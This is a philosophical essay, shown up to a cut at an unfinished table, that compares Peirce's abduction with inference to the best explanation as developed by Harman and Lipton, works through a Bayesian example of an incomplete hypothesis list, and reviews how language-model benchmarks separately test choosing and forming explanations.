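Paavola proposes dividing abduction into abductive inference, in which the reasoner consciously states the premises, and abductive instinct, in which unnoticed clues produce a guess by association. Both start from weak signs and end in a tentative suggestion. A detective who lists the clues and looks for a story to fit them is using abductive inference, while Peirce was using abductive instinct when he picked out the thief among the waiters. Paavola acknowledges that the later Peirce did not keep the two apart, so the distinction is a proposal for improving Peirce's theory, not an interpretation of it.

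The dilemma also looks too sharp. Peirce thought that instinct and reason "shade into one another by imperceptible gradations", and that imagination and reflection always partly control human instinct. An inquirer cannot produce a hypothesis at will, but can go back over the facts, drop an unproductive line of thought, or learn more about the subject.

Paavola analyzes the inference using all three branches of Peirce's logic, which are critic, methodeutic and grammar (the study of what signs are and how they have meaning). Here Paavola finds an account of how facts suggest a hypothesis, which the 1903 schema leaves out. Peirce wrote in 1901 that facts do this by resembling the consequences the hypothesis would have. The scene at the port brings governors to mind because it resembles what one would expect to see if a governor rode by.

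Under critic, Paavola treats the conclusion of an abduction as slightly more than a bare possibility but less than a probability. Under methodeutic, he includes strategies for both finding hypotheses and choosing among them, such as attending to small details that do not fit. He offers these strategies as an alternative to explaining good guesses by instinct.

Resemblance works well in the governor example because Peirce already had some idea of how governors ride. It works less well for a new hypothesis, because nobody has yet worked out its consequences and so nobody can notice that the facts resemble them. A physicist might start from a partial resemblance to something familiar, as Maxwell did with billiard balls, but would still have to work out where it ends.

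### What justifies guessing

Bellucci and Pietarinen stress that Peirce wanted to justify abduction as a form of reasoning, not any particular hypothesis. Abduction could therefore be justified even if having an idea involves no reasoning that anyone can check. A good record of guessing is a reason to keep guessing, but not much of a reason to believe the latest guess, because a physicist who needs a dozen guesses to find the truth is wrong eleven times.

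Peirce's defense of abduction is circular, and he argued that it must be. In 1865 he reasoned that if the three kinds of inference are distinct, none can be proved by another. If we could prove the principle of abduction by deduction, for instance, abduction would just be a form of deduction. So any argument for abduction must itself be an abduction. Bellucci and Pietarinen put his later version in the form of the 1903 schema: theories that people reached by abduction have turned out true surprisingly often; if abduction were valid, this would be a matter of course; hence there is reason to think that it is valid. Inquirers then test this conclusion, like any other hypothesis, against the history of science.

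Fann called this viciously circular. Bellucci and Pietarinen reply that the circle follows from the distinctness of the three kinds of inference, and that the historical test adds a check. But Kapitan denies that abduction is a distinct kind, so he has no reason to accept a circle on that ground. The appeal to the historical test also has a weakness, because in 1910 Peirce described the statistical argument from the history of science as itself abductive, and warned that "we must be on our guard against a begging of the question".

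Bellucci and Pietarinen's account is more helpful on where instinct belongs. In a 1905 draft letter, Peirce distinguished the cause of abduction's validity, which is the mind's natural tendency toward the truth, from the reason for trusting it, which is "the reason of despair". The next page is lost, but they conclude from other manuscripts that he meant we must either reason abductively or give up hope of knowing things.

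On this account, instinct explains why guesses succeed, but an inquirer does not have to cite it as a premise. Evolution may likewise explain why people can count, yet arithmetic is still reasoning. This resolves one part of the dilemma, because abduction can depend on instinct for its success and still be an inference. The other part remains because, unlike a sum, which people can check line by line, a new idea arrives without any steps to check.

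### What the two-phase reading settles

Peirce's late texts are good evidence that he meant abduction to include both forming and ranking hypotheses. In 1901 he gave the name abduction to the first stage of inquiry, which he said consists in "the invention, selection, and entertainment of the hypothesis". In another text of that year he called the first starting of a hypothesis an inferential step that includes preferring one hypothesis over others. In 1908 he described the first stage as running from "the bursting out of the startling conjecture" to the final estimate of its plausibility. If abduction has two phases, that would explain why he defined it at different times as forming, adopting and choosing a hypothesis.

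Other scholars had already read Peirce this way. In 1982, C. F. Delaney distinguished two "moments" of abduction. According to Timothy Shanahan's summary in *The First Moment of Scientific Inquiry*, the first depends on the creative imagination of gifted individuals and follows no rules. In the second, inquirers order the hypotheses by rules of economy. In *How did Abduction Get Confused with Inference to the Best Explanation?* (2015), McAuliffe similarly defines abduction as generating and selecting hypotheses to test. Mohammadian names only Delaney and McAuliffe as his predecessors, but Paavola also wrote in 2004 that generation and preliminary evaluation are both essential to abduction.

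The two-phase reading is the best single account of Peirce's late usage, but that usage was not uniform. A few passages do not fit the reading, such as the sentence in the Carnegie application that puts ranking after abduction, and the 1911 letter that equates retroduction with conjecture. Paavola finds the combined view mainly around 1900 and more emphasis on conjecture alone in later years, though the 1908 description is an exception.

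The same passages fit both Mohammadian's reading and Kapitan's, because Kapitan also thought that Peirce included both forming and ranking hypotheses. Two activities can follow one another, serve one purpose and share a name without being a single inference. Mohammadian has shown that Peirce could consistently regard forming and ranking as one inference, which is enough for a reading of Peirce but does not show that Peirce was right.

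The reading also adds little about how people invent hypotheses. Colligation is the most promising place to look, because inquirers can choose which facts to bring together. The doctors who first described AIDS had to treat the pneumonia and the cancer as parts of one problem before they could look for a common cause. In Peirce's 1903 description of this kind of work, we go through a mass of facts, find them "a confused snarl", and try to write them down in some order. Then it suddenly occurs to us that they would fall into place if we assumed something we do not know to be true. He did not explain why it occurs to us. If two doctors study the same case reports and only one thinks of a failing immune system, Mohammadian or Delaney can add only that this doctor had the better insight or the more creative imagination.

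## Harman's inference to the best explanation and how it relates to abduction

Doctors had to decide whether to believe the idea of a failing immune system, however it first occurred to someone. Peirce left that decision to experimental testing. Since the 1960s, many philosophers have held that inference to the best explanation (IBE) can also settle whether to believe a hypothesis. IBE means believing the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its rivals.

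### What Harman argued in 1965

Inference to the best explanation (IBE) takes its name from Gilbert Harman's article *The Inference to the Best Explanation* (1965). The article is about enumerative induction, not Peirce or scientific discovery. In enumerative induction, we go from "all observed A's are B's" to "all A's are B's", or at least to the prediction that the next A will be a B. Harman argued that every warranted inference of this sort is a special case of IBE.

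Harman began by arguing that we need IBE even if we also use enumerative induction. A detective who concludes that the butler did it reasons that no other explanation of all the facts is plausible or simple enough to accept. A physicist who infers that there are subatomic particles cannot be extrapolating from observed particles, because the data are of a different sort. When we trust a witness, we infer that she testifies as she does because she believes it, and that she believes it because she saw it happen. We stop trusting her if we learn that she would profit from our believing her. Harman admitted that he could not rule out a complicated enumerative induction that would cover such cases, but he thought that anyone who believed in one should produce it.

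Harman then argued that IBE makes enumerative induction unnecessary as a separate form of inference. Suppose that every bean we have drawn from one of Peirce's bags is white. Perhaps the bag holds only white beans, or perhaps someone is picking out white ones to make us think so. As long as our total evidence makes the trick the worse explanation, we may infer that all the beans are white. If we learn that the person handing us the beans has bet on their color, we may no longer infer this, even though we have seen just as many white beans as before. Enumerative induction fits both situations, so it cannot account for the difference.

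This is a good argument that sound inductions depend on excluding rival hypotheses, but a less convincing one that they depend on explanation. A defender of enumerative induction could say that the inference always assumed a fair sample, and that the bet is evidence that the sample is not fair. "All the beans in the bag are white" also does little to explain why this bean is white.

Harman's other argument concerned knowledge. Suppose he reads on the department's notice board that the philosopher Stuart Hampshire will give a paper in Princeton tonight, and infers that Hampshire will give a paper somewhere tonight. The organizers canceled the meeting weeks ago, but Hampshire happens to be speaking in New York. Harman's conclusion is true and well supported, but he does not know it, because he reached it through a false intermediate step. Similarly, a reader does not learn a fact from a reference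 book if a misprint has by chance turned the author's mistake into a truth. The reader's inference must therefore include the step that the sentence is there because an expert believed it. An inference to the best explanation of the sentence includes this step, whereas an inference from the correlation between what such books print and what is true omits it.

On Harman's account, several hypotheses will usually explain the evidence, and "one must be able to reject all such alternative hypotheses" before an inference to one of them is warranted. He suggested comparing them by asking which is simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc, and which explains more, but he declined to elaborate. In a later paper, *Competition for Evidential Support*, he added that the principles for deciding which hypotheses compete were still obscure. Hypotheses can compete without contradicting each other. For example,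 a building can have both a leaking pipe and a blocked gutter, but once the pipe accounts for the damp, the damp is little reason to suspect the gutter.

Harman mentions abduction in one sentence, before his argument starts, where he writes that inference to the best explanation (IBE) "corresponds approximately" to what others had called abduction, the method of hypothesis, eliminative induction and three other things. He said he preferred his own term because the others could mislead. He did not mention Peirce, and neither of his arguments uses the comparison. Aizawa (2025), in *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, calls the remark "stage setting", which seems right. Anyone who cites it as authority for equating IBE with Peirce's abduction is relying on a comparison that Harman never defended.

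### Lipton's filters

Harman said almost nothing about where the rival hypotheses come from or what makes one explanation better than another. Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, worked on both questions. In the 2004 edition of his book, as Mohammadian reconstructs it, an inquirer applies two filters and then, if necessary, ranks the remaining hypotheses.

The first filter narrows the possible explanations of a phenomenon to a few live options. Background beliefs exclude some explanations from the start, which is why astronomers do not stop to reject astrological ones. Asking "why this rather than that?" instead of "why this?" excludes others. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in Vienna, wanted to know why so many women at his hospital died of childbed fever. The hospital had two maternity wards, and far more women died in the first. Poor diet might have explained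 the fever, but women in both wards ate the same food, so diet could not explain the difference between the wards.

The second filter is experiment. Women in the two wards gave birth in different positions, so Semmelweis changed the position in the first ward, but the deaths continued. He also noticed that medical students examined women straight after autopsies, but only in the first ward. When he had the students disinfect their hands, mortality there fell to the level of the other ward. The philosopher Dana Tulodziecki showed in 2013 that the real Semmelweis sometimes ignored explanations available to him, so the case illustrates Lipton's method better than it proves that scientists follow it.

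Often more than one hypothesis remains after the experiments. The inquirer then has to compare the remaining hypotheses by their explanatory virtues, such as precision, simplicity, scope, and whether they describe a mechanism or unify facts that had seemed unrelated. Even then, the inquirer may decline to believe the best one. Lipton (2000) wrote in *Inference to the Best Explanation* that a more accurate but less memorable name would limit the inference to available, competing explanations and add "when the best one is sufficiently good".

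### Lovely and likely explanations

"Best" could mean the most probable explanation, which Lipton called the likeliest, or the one that would give us the most understanding if it were true, which he called the loveliest. The likeliest explanation may not be the loveliest. For example, the explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power is very likely but not at all lovely. Lipton argued that IBE should mean inference to the loveliest explanation. Telling scientists to infer the likeliest one would be as uninformative as explaining the success of great chefs by saying that they cook the tastiest meals. He claimed that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness.

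To defend this claim, Lipton had to identify the features that make an explanation lovely, show that scientists tend to judge lovely explanations likely, and show that they do so because of the loveliness. The last task is the hardest because scientists' reasoning can sometimes be described without reference to explanation. Semmelweis, for example, compared two wards that differed in one suspicious respect, which fits John Stuart Mill's method of difference. Lipton replied that the competing accounts of inference fail in too many other cases, and that scientists' use of loveliness is the best explanation of why their judgments match it. The second reply is itself an inference to the best explanation, so a critic of IBE has no reason to accept it.

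Even if scientists do reason this way, it is unclear why the truth should be lovely. Lipton himself asked, "Why should we suppose that ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds?" He answered only that the success of any other inductive method would be equally mysterious. Bas van Fraassen, the best-known critic of IBE, argued that a theory that explains more must say more, and so has more ways of being false. Douven answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main entry on abduction that this is obvious only when one theory consists of another plus some extra claims. For example, special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory make the same predictions, and physicists generally find relativity the better explanation, but nobody can say in what sense it has more ways of being false.

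Douven cites experiments with mixed results on how well people use such considerations. Tania Lombrozo found in 2007 that people sometimes greatly overrate the probability of simpler explanations. In a later analysis of other experiments, Douven found that participants who gave more weight to how well a hypothesis explained the evidence tended to judge probabilities more accurately.

### Are abduction and IBE the same?

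| Inference | Input | Output | Attitude to the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce's late abduction, on the two-phase reading | A surprising fact | A few hypotheses, ranked for testing | Suspicion, and readiness to test |
| Peirce's late induction | A hypothesis and predictions from it | A verdict based on the tests | Provisional acceptance, revision or rejection |
| Harman's IBE | Evidence and the hypotheses that would explain it | The hypothesis that explains it best | Belief that it is true |
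| Lipton's IBE | Evidence and the live options | The best explanation, if it is good enough | Belief that it is true or nearly so |
| Aizawa's abduction | An experimental result and at least one hypothesis | A hypothesis that explains the result | Some support, with or without warrant |

Several philosophers have identified abduction with IBE. Ian Hacking wrote in 1983 that IBE was an old idea and that Peirce had called it "the method of hypothesis, or abduction". Lipton described Peirce's abduction as one version of his own model, citing only paragraphs 5.180 to 5.189 of the *Collected Papers*, which end with the 1903 schema. But the schema's conclusion is that there is reason to suspect that A is true, and comparing explanations cannot turn this into the conclusion that A is true.

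Jiang (2024), in *The relation of Peirce's abduction to inference to the best explanation*, still maintains that IBE is exactly what Peirce proposed. The argument is weak, since Jiang takes Peirce's schema to end with the probability that the hypothesis is true, which is not in Peirce's wording. Jiang also illustrates deduction with an inference from shadows on a patient's lungs to coronavirus infection, but this is an example of what Peirce in 1878 called hypothesis.

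Other philosophers take the opposite extreme and think that abduction and IBE differ in kind. Hintikka argued in 1998 that explaining a fact means finding auxiliary facts and deducing the fact from them and a background theory. He thought that neither activity takes us beyond our premises as abduction does, so explanation is not abductive. This may be true of explaining, but IBE infers the truth of an explanation from its quality, and that inference certainly goes beyond its premises.

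Minnameier (2002), in *Peirce-Suit of Truth*, has a better argument, because he finds a place for IBE in Peirce's system by identifying it with what the late Peirce called qualitative induction. In 1905 Peirce wrote that after the tests an inquirer judges whether the hypothesis "should be regarded as proved", is on its way there, needs changing, or deserves no more attention. This judgment is much closer to what Harman's detective decides than anything in Peirce's late account of abduction. The match is not exact, because Peirce's inquirer derives predictions from the hypothesis and then checks them, whereas the detective may have all the evidence before suspecting the butler. Minnameier also thinks that Peirce's induction ends in expectations about further cases, not in the conclusion that a theory is true. Harman's IBE therefore has the same function as Peirce's induction but allows a stronger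 conclusion with less testing.

Daniel Campos and McAuliffe go further and deny that abduction is even a forerunner of IBE. In *Peirce and the Neo-Peirceans*, Aizawa (2025) quotes Campos as saying that abduction is an account of how people generate hypotheses, while Lipton's IBE covers both generating and evaluating them. If that were right, IBE would include what abduction does, so the two would be related. *A distinção entre abdução e inferência da melhor explicação* (2021) therefore reads Campos as drawing only a partial distinction, and argues for a complete one.

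McAuliffe traces the confusion of abduction with inference to the best explanation (IBE) through Harman, van Fraassen, Lipton and Paul Thagard, and concludes that "abduction" was never a proper synonym for IBE. Aizawa finds this uncharitable to Harman, who wrote only of an approximate correspondence, and points out that a precursor need not be identical to what follows it. They disagree less than their tone suggests, because McAuliffe accepts that Thagard found a sense in which Peirce's early work anticipates IBE. The dispute is mostly about whether his late work does too.

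### Mohammadian's equation

Mohammadian takes a position between these extremes. Both abduction and IBE reduce an enormous number of possible explanations to a few plausible ones, and both rank hypotheses by similar criteria. But in abduction, insight also invents hypotheses, while Lipton's first filter only limits their number. Peirce's inquirer also ranks hypotheses before testing them, to decide which to test, while Lipton's ranks those that have already passed their tests, to decide which to believe.

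Mohammadian explains both differences historically. He traces the lack of invention in IBE to Reichenbach's separation of discovery from justification, and shows that Peirce was one of the first people it was used against. In 1936 Ernest Nagel, reviewing a book by Reichenbach, suggested that Peirce's remarks on testing theories came closer to what scientists do. Reichenbach took Nagel to mean abduction. In his reply of January 1938, he distinguished discovery from justification and complained that Peirce had confused the psychology of discovery with the logical relation between theories and facts. The reply appeared some months before the book in which historians usually locate the distinction.

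The other development was the problem of underdetermination, where several incompatible theories fit the same evidence. Peirce, unlike Lipton, expected that enough testing would leave only "the sole true explanation", so he did not need to rank explanations afterwards. Mohammadian sums up the history by saying that IBE is abduction minus the context of discovery plus underdetermination.

The equation leaves out testing. Mohammadian himself points out that Lipton's second filter includes what Peirce called deduction and induction. The equation also fits Lipton better than Harman, whose article has no separate testing stage and does not discuss underdetermination. The shared criteria also serve different purposes in the two rankings. Peirce usually wanted simple hypotheses tested early because that saves effort, while Lipton treated simplicity as a sign of truth.

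Some scholars think Peirce's pragmatism protected him from underdetermination, because two theories with the same conceivable effects would be one theory. Mohammadian answers that Peirce, in his later work, counted possible effects as well as actual ones. Two theories can therefore agree on all the evidence we have and still be rivals, because they differ on evidence we might collect later. This is correct, but it troubles Peirce's patient scientist very little, since the testing can go on. IBE is for people who have to decide what to believe now, and for them underdetermination is a pressing problem.

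### The case for the justificatory reading

A defender of the justificatory reading can cite Peirce's early account of "hypothesis" instead of Harman's remark. Even Minnameier, who insists that abduction and IBE are different, agrees that "hypothesis" then had the role that IBE has now. Harman could have used Peirce's torn-paper example alongside the butler example.

The best late text for this reading comes from 1901, in the manuscript that also contains Peirce's advice on choosing hypotheses economically. There he says that we have to adopt a hypothesis "which is likely in itself, and renders the facts likely", and he calls this step abduction. These two conditions correspond to the quantities multiplied in Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, which are the probability of the hypothesis beforehand and the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. On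 this reading, we adopt the governor hypothesis because governors are common enough in provincial capitals and a governor would probably ride under a canopy, which are both reasons to think that the man is the governor.

The same manuscript limits how much we can read into the phrase "likely in itself". In passages that Aizawa quotes, Peirce says that we adopt such a hypothesis only "on probation" and that abduction is "merely preparatory". He also says that treating abduction and induction together as a simple argument is one of the worst and most common confusions in the logic of science. And since he usually used "likely" for what agrees with our preconceptions, the phrase may mean little more than natural or sensible, which would be a reason to test the hypothesis early.

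If a hypothesis can look promising before anyone is justified in believing it, the 1901 passage is consistent with Peirce's later remark that abduction "commits us to nothing" (5.602). A weak justificatory reading, on which abduction gives a hypothesis some initial credibility, is therefore defensible. The strong reading, on which explaining the facts well is enough to justify belief, fits what Peirce wrote in 1878 but not what he wrote in 1901 or 1903.

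### Abduction as confirmation

Aizawa studies how twentieth-century scientists argued from experiments and does not try to interpret Peirce. He finds that these scientists often supported a hypothesis by pointing out that it would explain a result. He calls this abduction, so he disagrees with those who reserve the word for the start of inquiry.

Aizawa illustrates this with Peirce's story of the Turkish port. Bellucci and Pietarinen had extended the story by supposing that governors speak French and wear long shirts under their coats. One deduces that the rider should do the same if he is the governor, checks that he does, and so confirms the hypothesis by induction. Aizawa instead makes the test result the starting point of another abduction: the man speaks French; if he were the governor, that would be a matter of course; hence there is reason to suspect that he is the governor.

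Aizawa's scientific example is the Hermann grid, a pattern of crossing bars in which people see faint smudges at the intersections. Baumgartner proposed that cells in the retina produce the illusion. Spillmann reasoned that, if so, shortening the bars should weaken the smudges, and found that it did. Peirce would call this deduction followed by induction. Aizawa says that Spillmann was also inferring the retinal hypothesis from a further fact that it would explain.

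Peirce might object that a successful prediction is not surprising and so cannot start an abduction. Aizawa drops the requirement of surprise. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who studied how nerves carry signals, had definite expectations about the effect of reducing the sodium around a nerve fiber. They still took the result to support their hypothesis because the hypothesis explained it.

This is a plausible description of how scientists write, but the rearranged schema does not show how the second result adds support. Its conclusion is still only that there is reason to suspect the man is the governor. On Peirce's account, the answer in French counts for more than the canopy because the hypothesis could have failed that test, but the schema makes no distinction between the two facts. To explain confirmation, Aizawa needs more than the fact that a hypothesis would make a result a matter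 of course.

His distinction between abduction and warranted abduction is more helpful. Aizawa points out that Harman required rival explanations to be eliminated because he was asking when an inference is warranted. It does not follow that people who infer an explanation have considered any rivals. Schurz imagined someone who sees footprints on a beach and unconsciously rejects millions of other explanations, including the radioactive decay of foot-shaped patches of sand. Aizawa replies that a walker who has never heard of radioactive decay cannot have ruled it out, consciously or otherwise. When someone proposes a rival explanation, scientists sometimes cite a precaution they took, such as cleaning a maze so that a rat could not follow a scent, and sometimes admit that they need another experiment. In *On Inferring Explanations and Inference to the Best Explanation* (2023), Davey also doubts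 that IBE, as philosophers usually conceive it, best describes how people infer explanations.

The Hermann grid also shows why warrant matters. Peter Schiller and Christina Carvey later argued that the retinal hypothesis could not explain why rotating the grid weakens the illusion, and proposed a theory that could. Spillmann's result had supported the retinal hypothesis, but he could not have learned from it about a rival that nobody had yet proposed.

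### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen made this difficulty into a general objection in 1989. Under IBE, we should believe the best explanation we have, but we can only compare explanations that somebody has thought of, and the best of these may be "the best of a bad lot". On Douven's account of the objection, IBE is reliable only if the best explanation we have considered would usually also be better than those we haven't. That would require us to be somehow predisposed to think of the best explanation, and van Fraassen saw no reason to assume that we are.

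Peirce's insight would be a privilege of this sort, but it allows the physicist up to a dozen guesses, with experiments to eliminate the bad ones. Someone who wants to believe the best of the current candidates needs the truth to be among them already. So Peirce's account of insight, even if accepted in full, does not guarantee that inference to the best explanation is safe.

The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier made the same kind of inference twice. In 1846 he explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. In 1859 he explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, which became known as Vulcan, and astronomers looked for it for decades. The correct explanation was general relativity, which Albert Einstein published in 1915 and which nobody could have considered as a candidate in 1859.

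In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that cases like Mercury are typical of fundamental science. Scientists repeatedly accepted one theory without conceiving of another that their evidence supported equally well and that later scientists came to accept. Charles Darwin, for instance, supposed that every part of a parent's body sends particles to the reproductive cells. According to Stanford, he did not seriously consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same line of hereditary material. Van Fraassen had said that nothing rules out such unconceived alternatives. Stanford made the stronger claim that they probably exist for today's theories too, and he offered the historical record as evidence.

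One reply is that there are now far more scientists, with better instruments and methods, so they may miss fewer alternatives than Darwin did. Stanford has answered that peer review and competition for grants make modern scientists more conservative. Neither point shows how often scientists now miss the right theory. The argument is much weaker for everyday matters, since people have long known what sorts of things make walls damp.

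Lipton's cleverer reply to van Fraassen was that scientists can rank hypotheses well only if their background beliefs are mostly true, and that they got many of those beliefs by ranking earlier hypotheses. So anyone who grants that scientists rank well must also grant that the truth has often been among the hypotheses they ranked. This argument works against a critic who grants that scientists rank well, but van Fraassen could withdraw that concession. Past success also does not show that the hypotheses scientists consider in a new field include the true one.

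Douven discusses three ways of repairing the inference itself.

- **Add a catch-all.** If the list consists of a pipe and a gutter, we can add "neither of these". One of the three must then be true. But "neither of these" makes no definite predictions, so we cannot say how well it explains anything.
- **Require a good explanation.** Alan Musgrave and Lipton let us believe the best explanation only if it is also satisfactory or good enough. This would stop us from accepting the least bad of several poor explanations. Nobody has a clear standard for "good enough", though, and Vulcan looked like a good explanation.
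- **Draw a weaker conclusion.** Theo Kuipers concludes only that the best explanation on the list is closer to the truth than the others on it. A comparison then supports a comparison, and we no longer need to assume that the list is complete. The cost is that we may not conclude that the explanation is true.

### What an incomplete list does to the numbers

Suppose the owner of the damp apartment learns that the neighbor was away, which rules out the bath. The owner now gives the leaking pipe a probability of 0.5, the blocked gutter 0.2, and all unlisted causes together 0.3. Then the owner notices the damp appears on cold, dry mornings and fades by the afternoon. A leaking pipe would produce this pattern with probability 0.1, and a blocked gutter 0.05. Assume the pattern has probability 0.6 if the cause is unlisted, since condensation would produce it.

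Statisticians call the first set of numbers priors and the second set likelihoods, though Peirce used the word "likelihood" differently. To apply Bayes' theorem, we multiply each prior by its likelihood and divide by the sum of these products.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Probability if only the list counts | Probability if everything counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking pipe | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 83% | 21% |
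| Blocked gutter | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 17% | 4% |
| Anything else | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | Left out | 75% |

The pipe is the best explanation on the list by a wide margin. An owner who considers only the list divides 0.05 by 0.06 and becomes 83 percent sure that the pipe is the cause, but including the remainder raises the divisor to 0.24 and lowers the result to 21 percent. The evidence and the comparison between the pipe and the gutter are the same in both calculations.

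In practice the owner would not know the figure of 0.6. The likelihood of "anything else" is an average over all the unlisted causes, weighted by how probable each one is, and the owner has no list of those causes from which to calculate it. If this likelihood were zero, the pipe's probability would be 83 percent. At 0.1 it would be 56 percent, and at 1 it would be 14 percent. The pipe's probability is above 50 percent only if the unknown likelihood is below about 0.13.

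The likelihood of the remainder does not affect the comparison between the listed hypotheses. The pipe is five times as probable as the gutter whatever that likelihood is, which supports Kuipers's modest conclusion. An owner choosing between testing the pipe and testing the gutter can therefore use the comparison, together with the costs, without knowing how complete the list is.

Requiring a good explanation also helps. The owner should have seen from the likelihood of 0.1 that the pipe explains the pattern badly. If the pipe's likelihood had been 0.9, its final probability would have been at least 59 percent, even if the unlisted causes made the pattern certain. But this minimum depends on 0.3 being the right probability to reserve for unlisted causes. If the owner should have reserved 0.9, keeping the listed causes in the same proportion, the minimum falls to about 7 percent. How much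 to reserve depends on how good the owner is at thinking of causes of damp, which the owner can't learn by comparing the pipe with the gutter.

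## Language models tested separately on forming and choosing explanations

People who rank hypotheses have usually thought of them too, so it is hard to measure the apartment owner's skill at thinking of causes for the damp on its own. Researchers can separate the two tasks more easily with language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can give a model a case with a list of possible explanations and ask it to choose one, then give it the same kind of case without the list.

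On the generative reading, only the task without the list tests abduction. The task with the list rarely tests the pursuit reading, because researchers nearly always ask for the most plausible explanation rather than the one most worth testing, and they leave out the resources a test would require. So the task they call selection is closer to Harman's IBE than to Peirce's economy of research. Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues introduced the list format in 2020 with a task called abductive natural language inference, in which a model reads two observations and picks the sentence that better explains how one led to the other.

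### Diagnoses with and without a list

*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than sixty papers on abduction in language models and finds the same ambiguity as in Peirce. Some researchers used the term for choosing an explanation from a fixed list, and others used it for writing one from scratch. The survey adopts a two-stage definition modeled on Lipton's account of IBE. A reasoner first generates candidate hypotheses, by recalling a familiar pattern or inventing something new, and then picks the best using criteria such as simplicity and predictive power. This resembles the two-phase reading, except that it selects the best explanation instead of the next hypothesis to test.

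Salimi and colleagues also tested eleven models, the newest being OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Developers have since released stronger models, so the differences between tasks are now more informative than the scores. Three datasets had two versions, one for choosing explanations and one for forming them.

| Dataset | Choosing | Best score | Forming | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART (short stories) | Pick which of two sentences connects two observations | 87.2% correct (people: 91.4%) | Write the connecting sentence | 94.0% judged valid |
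| e-CARE (everyday causes) | Pick which of two causes led to an event | 88.0% correct (people: 92.0%) | State the principle that links a given cause to its effect | 95.6% judged valid |
| DDXPlus (medical cases) | Rank the listed diagnoses | Right one in top three: 98.7% | Name three diagnoses without a list | Right one among them: 63.0% |

The first two rows do not show that models are better at forming hypotheses than at choosing them. In ART, a choice is correct only if it matches the answer key, but a written hypothesis only has to be accepted by another language model. In the forming version of e-CARE, the researchers supplied the cause along with the effect, so the model did not have to produce one.

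DDXPlus allows a fairer comparison, because success means nearly the same thing in both versions. All eleven models did worse without the list, by 36 to 48 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the test's design. Three random picks from a list of ten would include the right diagnosis 30 percent of the time. Without a list, the model also has to name the disease precisely. Another model graded the answers, with instructions to reject any disease broader or narrower than the correct diagnosis, so "pneumonia" would be a miss if the right answer was bacterial pneumonia.

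The forming version of DDXPlus is also an example of what Magnani calls selective abduction, because every disease in it already has a name. It tests whether a model thinks of the right known disease, but not whether it could describe a new one, as doctors did with AIDS in 1981.

In other datasets, the difficulty depends at least as much on the details of the task as on whether the model is forming or choosing an explanation. The murder mysteries in the MuSR dataset list the suspects, but the best model picked the culprit in only 68.0 percent of them, compared with 92.1 percent for people. Some forming tasks, however, are nearly trivial. In AbductionRules, a model reads a small set of rules and supplies the missing fact that would make a statement provable. GPT-5.4 succeeded 99.6 percent of the time.

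In a similar dataset, ProofWriter, GPT-5.4 had to list every fact that would by itself do this, and it got the whole list right only 21.5 percent of the time. Of these tasks, this one comes closest to measuring whether a list of candidates is complete, the issue in van Fraassen's "best of a bad lot" objection. But the researchers could score it only because the dataset's rules determine which facts belong on the list, and we have no such rules for listing the possible explanations of a damp wall.

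Salimi and colleagues recommend that future tests judge a hypothesis partly by whether it leads to the right next step, such as ordering the right diagnostic test for a patient. Judging hypotheses this way would finally test something like the pursuit reading.

### Scoring a hypothesis nobody expected

A model that writes its own hypothesis may write a good one that is not in any answer key. Researchers can score the hypothesis by measuring its similarity to a reference explanation written by a person, or by having a second language model choose the better of the two. Salimi and colleagues used both methods, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge.

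The two methods can rank the same model very differently. In the UNcommonsense dataset, models explain unlikely outcomes. For example, someone dances terribly at a club and breaks a friend's toe, yet the friends keep inviting this person out. One explanation in the dataset is that they found the dancing hilarious. The judge's instructions were to prefer the explanation that made the outcome "less surprising", which is close to Peirce's description of explaining. It preferred GPT-5.4's explanations to the human ones 84 percent of the time, while no other model got above 57 percent. But GPT-5.4 came tenth out of eleven on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to the human explanations.

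Scoring against a reference answer penalizes a model for a good explanation that the reference's writer didn't think of. Using a language model as a judge avoids this, but a high score then shows only that the judge prefers the explanation, perhaps because it is lovely rather than likely. The judge is also choosing between explanations, so the score for forming explanations depends partly on how well the judge chooses.

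In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) used fixed answers instead of free text, with problems based on Peirce's early syllogisms. A model reads a rule (everything that was in the bag is white) and an observation (these balls are white). It then picks one of three answers: the balls were in the bag, they were not, or neither is a good explanation. Without worked examples, GPT-4 solved 42 percent of the 216 abduction problems and 72 percent of the 216 matching deductions.

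Abe and colleagues call this a simpler version of hypothesis generation, but the model only has to recognize a hypothesis it has been given. Frankfurt's objection to the 1903 schema applies here too, because someone else has already thought of the hypothesis.

GPT-4 scored low on abduction because it never answered "neither", which was the right answer to half of the problems. Suppose the rule is instead that everything white was in the bag, and the balls are white. It follows that the balls were in the bag, but under this rule that does not explain why they are white. In every problem where "neither" was right, one of the other answers followed deductively in this way, so GPT-4 may have been answering a different question from the one the researchers intended. Eight worked examples raised Llama-3-70B's score from 37 to 75 percent but lowered GPT-4's to 29 percent. These models date from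 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

### Scoring a set of hypotheses

In *GEAR*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) test models without reference answers. They follow Peirce's definition of abduction as generating hypotheses, and reject IBE as a basis for tests because it does not specify what "best" means. In their problems, a model sees up to four examples of an input and its output, and its hypothesis is a short program that would produce each output from its input. The researchers then show the model its earlier programs and ask for a new one, stopping after three that do not run, contradict an example, or mostly repeat earlier predictions.

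They score the resulting set of programs on consistency, generalizability and diversity. A program is consistent if it fits the examples. Generalizability is the share of new inputs for which it gives a definite answer, and diversity measures how much the programs disagree about new inputs. In one illustration, the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all give the output 1. At least three rules fit these examples, and we can compare their predictions on a few inputs.

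| Hypothesis | Input 1 | Input 10 | Input 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
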